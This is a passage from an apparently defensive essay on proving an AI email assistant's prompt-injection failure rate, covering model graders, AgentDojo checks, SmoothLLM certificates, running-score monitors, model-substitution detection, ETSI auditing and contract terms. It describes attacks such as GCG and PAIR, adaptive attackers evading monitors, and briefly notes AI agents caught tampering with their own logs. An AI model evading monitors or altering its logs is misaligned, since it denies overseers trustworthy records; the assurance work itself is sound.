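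Sensitivity can be much lower than 80 percent. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that carry out transactions for real customers, found that a model grader caught about a fifth of the kinds of defect that people identified. At that sensitivity, the zero-failure test would need about 149,800 trials. In one batch, the grader reported no defects, but human reviewers confirmed 23. No correction can help there, because the formula gives zero or a negative number when r is zero.

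Measuring s requires known failures, which a good assistant rarely produces. The tester can get some by attacking an undefended model, but the grader may be better at recognising those failures than the assistant's own. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that graders validated on ordinary outputs could become unreliable on the outputs of attacked models, and on models other than the one used to validate them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one calibration across models assumes the grader behaves the same way on all of them. It adds that the correction becomes unstable when s and f are close, because the formula divides by their difference.

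If the grader catches 80 of 100 known failures, the 95 percent lower bound on its sensitivity s is only about 72 percent, and a cautious tester would plan the test around 72 percent rather than 80. The method in *Noisy but Valid* allows for this uncertainty automatically by setting a stricter pass mark when people have labelled fewer examples.

A model grader can also be attacked, since it may read the same malicious text as the assistant. Nasr and colleagues found that automated graders could be fooled, so they checked all their successful attacks by hand. This check catches attacks wrongly scored as successes, but not attacks that worked and that the grader failed to report.

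### Checking what the system did

When the failure is an action, the tester can often avoid a model grader. AgentDojo runs each agent in a simulated environment and uses ordinary code to check whether, for example, the agent sent an email or transferred money. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives the unreliability of model graders as the reason for this design.

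Such a check gives consistent results, but its rule can be too narrow. In an example from *AgentArmor* (2025), the attacker wants a copy of every unread email. If the agent sends all but one, AgentDojo records a failed attack, even though the mail company would count a single leaked email as a failure. AgentDojo also records a failed attack if the agent misspells the attacker's address. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that four of the five benchmarks it examined rely mainly on such yes-or-no checks, and that these checks miss many partial successes.

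*Render Before Reading* (2026) therefore reports a second, looser score that also counts attempts with wrong or missing details. It also reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under the standard instructions. In the logs, however, the agent often put off financial actions because it lacked details, so the researchers changed the instructions to tell it that it had enough information to act. The tester should also check that the assistant completes the same kinds of action when the user asks for them.

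The mail company can run its check on a test mail server that records every message the assistant tries to send. If none of the test tasks requires writing to an outsider, any message to one is suspicious, even if it translates or paraphrases the confidential text, which a search for exact passages from the file would miss. People can then read the recorded messages and decide which contain confidential content. The company also needs a separate set of tasks with legitimate outside recipients, because an attacker might exploit one of those.

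A model grader is still useful when the failure is only in the meaning of a text, as when a summary misleads an employee. In most of their scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues used code to check whether the agent took the harmful action and a model to judge whether its answer concealed that action.

The company can add these terms to its contract:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Source of attacks | The tester draws each attack at random from a written list of goals, techniques, languages and user tasks; the supplier does not see the texts before the test |
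| Variety | No technique makes up more than 5% of the trials on a route, and the tester reports the results for each technique |
| Comparison | The tester runs the same attacks on an undefended assistant of similar ability and reports how many succeed |
| Scoring | A test mail server records every message to an outsider, and two people read each one |
| Model graders | The tester may use one only where code cannot detect the failure, and lengthens the test to allow for the failures it misses |

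### Mathematical certificates

Tests can only sample the attacks that somebody thought of. Randomised smoothing, developed for image recognition, can cover attacks that nobody has tried, if they fall within a defined set of changes to an input. The method makes many randomly altered copies of the input, classifies each one and takes a majority vote.

For example, a filter could blank out each character of a message with a probability of 90 percent and judge what is left. Suppose it judges 80 percent of the copies of a malicious message to be malicious, and the attacker then changes three characters. All three are blank in 0.9³, or 73 percent, of the copies, so the change can affect at most 27 percent of them, and "malicious" keeps at least 53 percent of the vote. With four changed characters, the guaranteed share drops to 46 percent and the majority is no longer certain.

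The guarantee covers every possible change of three characters, but not an attacker who adds a sentence. Because the filter estimates the 80 percent from a limited number of copies, the guarantee holds only with a stated level of confidence. Few filters could accurately classify an email with nine-tenths of its characters missing.

SmoothLLM applies the idea to jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. It randomly changes some characters in several copies of a prompt, runs the model on each, and returns an answer that agrees with the majority. Its original certificate assumed that an attack always fails once at least k characters of the attacker's added text have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) tested this assumption on two older seven-billion-parameter models and found that some attacks survived. It replaced the assumption with a tolerance ε,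 the largest probability that an attack still works after k or more changes.

In their worked example, an organisation sets ε at 5 percent and wants to stop at least 95 percent of attacks. For one kind of attack on the model Llama 2, the share that still worked after k random changes was about

0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

This falls below 5 percent when k is at least 5.49, so the organisation sets k at 6. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them added by the attacker, and SmoothLLM changes 24 at random. At least six of the changes land in the attacker's text about 98 percent of the time. Each copy therefore has at least a 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93 percent, chance of being safe. Kumarappan and Mehrotra recommend ten copies. That is more than enough, since by their formula three would stop over 98 percent of attacks.

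With ten copies, the formula gives a rate of about 1 successful attack in 48,000, which would satisfy even the mail company's limit if every attack text worked on at most 5 percent of its altered copies. But the fitted curve gives only an average over many texts. The average would also be 5 percent if one text in 20 survived the changes every time and the rest never did. That one text would win the vote with any number of copies, so 1 attack in 20 would get through. A buyer should therefore ask for the survival rate of each text before relying on the certificate.

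The setting also depends on how the defence alters the prompt. Kumarappan and Mehrotra give another curve for changing one consecutive block of characters:

0.165 × e^(−0.1121k) + 0.0427

To get this below 5 percent, k would have to be 28, more than the 24 characters that SmoothLLM changes in the example. At a tolerance of 4 percent, no value of k would work.

The curve for scattered changes comes from GCG, an attack that adds a string of often meaningless characters and works only if they are almost exactly right. PAIR, which uses a language model to rewrite a request until the target complies, survives random changes much better because its effect comes from the meaning of the text. A certificate fitted to GCG doesn't cover PAIR. Refitting the curve to PAIR would mean a larger k or a higher tolerance, and the result would still apply only to attacks about as fragile as the ones tested.

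Counting changed characters is also a poor way to define a set of similar attacks. An email that asks the assistant to forward a file makes the same request after six typos, and the assistant may well understand it. A paraphrase can replace nearly every character and keep the same request, so a guarantee for a few changed letters doesn't cover it. Nobody has a measure of distance between meanings that is as simple as counting characters.

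## Showing after deployment that the requirement has been broken

If the mail server sends one message to an address that isn't on the approved list, a single log entry proves a breach of the company's absolute clause. The rate clause allows some wrongful sends, so one by the assistant proves almost nothing about whether it has broken that clause. An assistant exactly at the limit of 1 in 10,000 would attempt two wrongful sends a year on average, and one with a fifth of that rate would still have a 33 percent chance of attempting at least one in a year.

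To prove from a year's incidents that the assistant exceeded the limit, the company needs more wrongful sends than an assistant within the limit would plausibly produce. The count includes sends that the recipient check blocked, because the limit applies before the check. An assistant exactly at the limit would produce five or more wrongful sends in 5.3 percent of years and six or more in 1.7 percent, so the company needs at least six to reject, at the 5 percent significance level, the hypothesis that the assistant is within the limit.

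| True failure rate | Expected wrongful sends a year | Chance of six or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (the limit) | 2 | 1.7% |
| 2 in 10,000 | 4 | 21% |
| 3 in 10,000 | 6 | 55% |
| 5 in 10,000 | 10 | 93% |

An assistant that fails three times as often as the contract allows would produce too few wrongful sends to prove a breach in almost half of all years. Over three years, 11 wrongful sends would prove a breach, and the tripled rate would produce at least that many 97 percent of the time, but the supplier will probably have replaced the model by then. A breach on a single route is even harder to prove. If a route carries a quarter of the attacks, proof requires three wrongful sends in a year, and a tripled rate would produce three or more in only 19 percent of years.

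Leaked files are too rare to help much in showing that the requirement has been broken. The company tolerates 0.1 leaks a year, so there is a 9.5 percent chance of at least one leak in a year even if everything works as planned. The chance of two is only 0.5 percent, so two leaks in a year would show that the whole arrangement leaks too often, but not whether the assistant or the recipient check is the cause.

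### Rerunning the message that worked

The company can learn more by rerunning a successful message than by waiting for five more incidents. The draft contract already requires the supplier to rerun it 1,000 times. If 500 of those runs succeed, the message works about half the time, which is 5,000 times the limit. The limit applies to the message that works best after an attacker has practiced, so this message alone proves a breach if an attacker within the attack profile could have found it.

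The supplier's obvious defence is that the attacker fell outside the profile, for example by using stolen design documents or practising for more than 10,000 runs. Usually nobody will know who wrote the email. The contract should therefore say that the attacker is presumed to fit the profile unless the supplier shows otherwise.

A rerun is a fair test only under the original conditions, so the company has to save the employee's request and the other messages and files the assistant could see, and record the versions of the model and its filters. If the supplier has already withdrawn that model, nobody can repeat the test.

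### Attacks that nobody counted

The yearly test also assumes that the company knows how many attacks arrived and how many succeeded. In practice it misses some of both:

measured rate = true rate × (share of successes noticed) / (share of attempts counted)

Suppose the true rate is 3 in 10,000, so that six of the 20,000 attacks succeed. If the company notices three successes but recognises only 5,000 of the attacks, it measures 6 in 10,000, twice the true rate. If it notices one success and recognises 15,000 attacks, it measures about 0.7 in 10,000 and concludes that the assistant is within its limit. An underestimate is probably more likely, because the recipient check reveals the wrongful sends it blocks but lets those to approved addresses through without flagging them.

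The number of unreported incidents can't be calculated from the number of known incidents alone. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022), which deals with problems that residents report, proves that the number of observed incidents doesn't by itself determine the reporting rate. If three incidents are known, there could have been only three, or there could have been thirty, of which a tenth were reported.

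A second, separate list of attacks helps somewhat. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, then seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If one detector finds n₁ attacks, another finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the company's filter finds 6,000 attacks, employees report 2,000, and 1,200 are on both lists. The estimated total is 10,000 attacks. But the filter and the employees both tend to catch the obvious attacks, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If there were 20,000 attacks and the lists were independent, only about 600 would be on both. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026), which applies the method to incomplete logs of AI agents, identifies this dependence as the method's known weakness. The estimate also rests on an assumption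 that can't be tested with the data.

### Planting attacks in the live system

The company can avoid much of this guesswork by sending itself attacks, since it then knows how many it sent and can follow each one. Airports test baggage screening this way, using software that inserts X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags and records whether the security officer notices.

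In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,199,838 planted images shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years, and compared the results with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. An officer's odds of passing a covert test were about 46 percent higher for each standard deviation increase in performance on planted images. But officers caught a larger share of the planted images than of the items in covert tests, where they caught 79 percent. Some planted images look artificial, and officers may have come to recognise images they had seen before.

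The mail company should expect the same bias. It should word its planted emails differently each time, using the tester's list of techniques, and leave out anything that would let the supplier identify them as tests. Each email should ask for a dummy file to be sent to an address the company controls, so that a successful attack does no harm.

About 100 images per officer were enough to roughly compare officers who miss perhaps one threat in five. Checking for a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes far more test items. Repeating the five-failure acceptance test on all four routes over a year would take about 420,000 planted messages. That is less than 1 percent of the assistant's mail, whereas planted items appeared in 2.9 percent of the airport's images.

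The company can also use planting to estimate how many successful attacks it overlooks. A good assistant will rarely fall for a planted attack, so the company should make some wrongful sends itself, including some to approved addresses, and count how many its staff notice. If they notice 40 out of 50, five known incidents suggest about six in total.

### Monitoring with a running score

A passed acceptance test gives no protection against an attacker who waits until it is over. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, calculates the expected number of extra failures that such an attacker can cause:

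H × (v − p) × c

H is the number of uninspected uses after the test, v is the failure rate under attack, p is the failure rate without an attack, and c is the chance that an unattacked system passes the test. A stricter test reduces the total only if it also makes good systems fail the test more often. In an experiment with AgentDojo's banking tasks, all 48 runs passed the test, and the attacker then caused failures in 96 of 192 tasks. None of the 191 scored tasks without an attack failed.

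The company can keep checking the assistant after deployment by reversing the sequential test it used for acceptance. The score again starts at 1. After each attempt, the company multiplies it by the probability of that result if the rate of wrongful sends were 3 in 10,000, divided by the probability if the rate were at the limit. Each wrongful send therefore triples the score, and each harmless attempt lowers it by 0.02 percent. The monitor signals when the score reaches 20. If the assistant is within its limit, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5 percent. Three wrongful sends in the first 1,500 attempts, or about four weeks, would trigger the signal.

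This monitor reacts slowly after a long period without failures. After a year without a wrongful send, the score is about 0.018, and it would take seven wrongful sends in quick succession to raise the alarm. The cumulative sum chart, a control chart that E. S. Page published in 1954, avoids this delay by never letting the score fall below its starting value. This makes false alarms certain to occur eventually, so the designer controls the average time between them. With the same threshold of 20 and 20,000 attempts a year, an assistant whose failure rate is at the limit would cause a false alarm about once in 13 years. The chart would detect a rate of three times the limit after 11 months on average, and ten times the limit after two months.

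With 420,000 planted attacks a year, detecting the tripled rate would take about 16 days. False alarms would occur about every eight months, so the company would probably raise the threshold.

An attacker who knows the rule can also exploit a monitor designed for a single failure rate. At a rate just below 1.8 in 10,000, the original score tends to fall even though the assistant is well over its limit. Singh therefore averages the scores for many possible rates. An automated attacker that knew the averaging rule and could see the current score caused 3.81 violations per 24 tasks, compared with 12.00 without monitoring. Part of this reduction came from stopping the agent early, after about 12 tasks on average.

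Singh also proves an upper bound on the excess failures before the alarm, but for the mail company the bound is about 5,000 a year, which is too high to be useful. A simpler version of the test would average the scores for 2, 5, 20 and 100 times the limit. It would keep the 5 percent guarantee and raise the alarm after two wrongful sends in the first 1,000 attempts.

Many monitoring systems have no such guarantee because they repeat an ordinary statistical test on the latest data without correcting for earlier tests. *Who Drifted* (2026) tried a common version of this method on two sets of evaluation data in which nothing had changed. The method raised false alarms on 75 percent of the streams in one set and 67 percent in the other. The paper tracks changes in the grader separately.

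A monitor's formal guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026), one type of monitor with a guarantee signalled in all 135 runs on real forecasting data. The paper recommends reporting how often a monitor signals on clean data, and warns that responding to false alarms can itself cause harm. For the mail company, undercounting attacks would cause false alarms, because the monitor's data would include the wrongful sends but omit some of the harmless attempts that should lower the score. An alarm should therefore lead to a retest before any claim for damages.

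### Evidence about a model that has gone

All this evidence applies to one version of the assistant. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) gives an example from a system that retrieves documents for a language model. When the researchers replaced the model with a smaller one and kept the old calibration, the miss rate rose to 16.4 percent, above the 10 percent target. Recalibrating on fresh data held it at 9.9 percent.

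Retesting every new version also gives bad ones more chances to pass. If ten successive versions were all just over the limit, and each had a 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 40 percent. To hold that chance at 5 percent, the company could allow each version a 0.5 percent chance of passing, which would lengthen the zero-failure test from 29,956 trials to about 53,000.

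The company first has to know that the model has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that uses few tokens and needs only the model's answers. At its minimum randomness setting, a model nearly always starts its answer to a given prompt with the same word. For a few prompts, though, two words are almost exactly tied and the answer switches between them. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie. The test finds such prompts by sending very short random inputs three times each. It records 50 answers to each of five prompts and later compares these with three new answers to each.

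A 23-day study of 53 commercial services found lasting changes in eight. One provider's public changelog confirmed that it had redirected requests for a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different, 14-billion-parameter one. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 a year for each service. A related method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) can detect a single step of further training, but only if the provider reveals the probabilities behind each answer.

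These tests also detect harmless changes, and they don't show whether the failure rate has risen. A detected change therefore justifies retesting the assistant but doesn't prove that it has broken the limit.

A provider might also send only some requests to a cheaper model. If a tenth of the mail assistant's requests went to a model that failed 1 percent of the time, the overall failure rate would be about 11 in 10,000, even if the advertised model was exactly at the limit. *API-TAIL* (2026) checks for this by running a copy of the advertised model and counting the service's answers that the copy would have been very unlikely to write. The method first adjusts for legitimate differences in settings. With 200 requests, it detected 10 percent substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, but in one of the other three it never did. It wrongly flagged honest services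 at most 6.9 percent of the time.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes dishonest providers that recognise test questions and answer them with the right model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic. The mail company has a more basic problem, since it may reach the model only through the assistant, with no control over its settings and no copy of the model for comparison. The supplier should run the tests on its own model provider and share the results, and the contract should require notice of every change.

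### Continuous auditing under ETSI TS 104 008

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026) sets out a procedure for this kind of repeated checking. The organisation being audited, usually the provider, first turns its legal and other obligations into measurable requirements, each with a threshold, a measurement method and a schedule. Software then collects evidence such as logs and test results, compares it with the thresholds and produces a report. A new cycle starts on schedule, whenever the provider deploys a new model, or after an event such as a security anomaly. If the results miss the thresholds, the auditor must revoke or adjust the system's conformity status.

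The provider can audit itself or give an outside body access to the evidence. It can also import a component's status from the supplier, which would suit an assistant built on another company's model. ETSI presents the procedure as support for the monitoring that the EU AI Act requires after a product's release, though the Act doesn't prescribe this method.

The specification is much better on process than on statistics. In one of its examples, an assistant that summarises support tickets and must not reveal personal data passes with a measured leak rate of 0.3 percent against a threshold of 0.5 percent. The example gives neither a sample size nor a confidence interval. With three leaks in 1,000 outputs, the 95 percent upper bound would be about 0.8 percent, and the assistant would fail if that bound had to be below the threshold. Bringing the bound below 0.5 percent at the same measured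 rate would take about 3,700 outputs. ETSI requires the audited organisation to identify known sources of uncertainty when it designs the measurements, and recommends that it quantify or otherwise document the variation, but doesn't require the pass rule to allow for that variation.

Comparing the measured rate directly with the threshold works badly for very rare failures. The mail assistant would receive about 5,000 attacks in three months, so a single wrongful send would give a measured rate of 2 in 10,000, and the assistant would lose its status. An assistant whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit would lose its status 39 percent of the time. One at three times the limit would have no wrongful sends, and keep its status, 22 percent of the time. The company could use ETSI's triggers, roles and records, but should replace the threshold comparison with a running score or a full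 retest.

### Who has to prove what

In most legal systems, the party that alleges a breach of contract has to prove it. With failures this rare, that rule would decide nearly every dispute. Six wrongful sends in a year prove that the assistant is over the limit. But a year with none doesn't prove that it is within the limit, because the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after 20,000 attempts is still 1.5 in 10,000. Any number from zero to five is inconclusive, so the side that has to prove its case from those incidents will lose.

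The contract can divide the burden of proof. The supplier has to prove that each new version meets the limit, because it chose to release that version and can test it before anyone is at risk. The company has to prove a breach before it can claim damages. Even without proof of a breach, three wrongful sends in a year could oblige the supplier to repeat the acceptance test. An assistant with an error rate at a fifth of the limit would trigger a retest in fewer than 1 percent of years, and one at three times the limit would do so in 94 percent. An assistant exactly at the limit would trigger one in 32 percent of years, which is acceptable because a retest costs about $21,000.

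Each side holds records that the other needs. The company has the emails and the mail server's log of what the assistant tried to send. The supplier knows which model answered, which filters were running and whether someone practised the same attack on another account. Each has a reason to keep its records private, and perhaps not to preserve them. If one side can't produce its records for an incident, the contract should settle the disputed point in the other's favour. In ETSI's support-ticket example, evidence is kept for 180 days, which would be too short for a count that runs for a year.

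An outside auditor can examine both sides' records without showing either side the other's secrets. Reading reports that the supplier has selected isn't enough. The auditor needs permission to plant attacks and to rerun a message on the exact version that failed, so the supplier has to keep old versions available for a while. The auditor should take the record of sent messages from the mail server rather than the assistant, because researchers have caught AI agents tampering with their own logs.

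The supplier can detect a bad version much sooner than any one customer if it pools incidents from all its customers. Fifty customers like the mail company would face a million attacks a year, and with one month of their combined data the supplier would detect a tripled rate of successful attacks about 99 percent of the time. The supplier has little commercial reason to announce the result, so each contract should require it to report successful attacks on other customers, with those customers' names removed.

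### Duties after a single success

Incident-reporting laws mostly apply to individual events. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, gives an organisation 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the authorities unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as a death or serious damage to property. Neither law exempts a firm because its failure rate is within a contractual limit. One leaked file of personal data could therefore oblige the mail company to notify the authorities even if its supplier had met every term of its contract.

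Article 88 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation also ties a duty to a rate. A manufacturer must report a statistically significant increase, relative to its predictions, in the frequency or severity of certain less serious incidents if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk. The manufacturer must specify in advance how it will detect such an increase. A law on AI agents could copy this rule.

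The mail company's contract needs both kinds of duty. With only a rate, the supplier could leave a known weakness open until the sixth incident. With only duties after each incident, it could supply an assistant that failed every day, as long as it filed a report each time. The company can add these terms:

| Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|
| One wrongful send | Whoever notices it tells the other side within 24 hours; both preserve their records; the existing terms on suspension, reruns and repair apply |
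| A successful attack on another customer | The supplier sends the company the text and the rerun results within 24 hours |
| Three wrongful sends in a contract year, an alarm from the monitor, or an unannounced change of model | The supplier repeats the full acceptance test at its own expense |
| Six wrongful sends in a contract year with 20,000 attempts, or a text within the attack profile that works more than once in 1,000 reruns | This counts as a proven breach; the threshold of six changes with the number of attempts |
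| A dispute over any of these | An independent auditor examines both sides' records, plants attacks and reruns the message on the version that failed |
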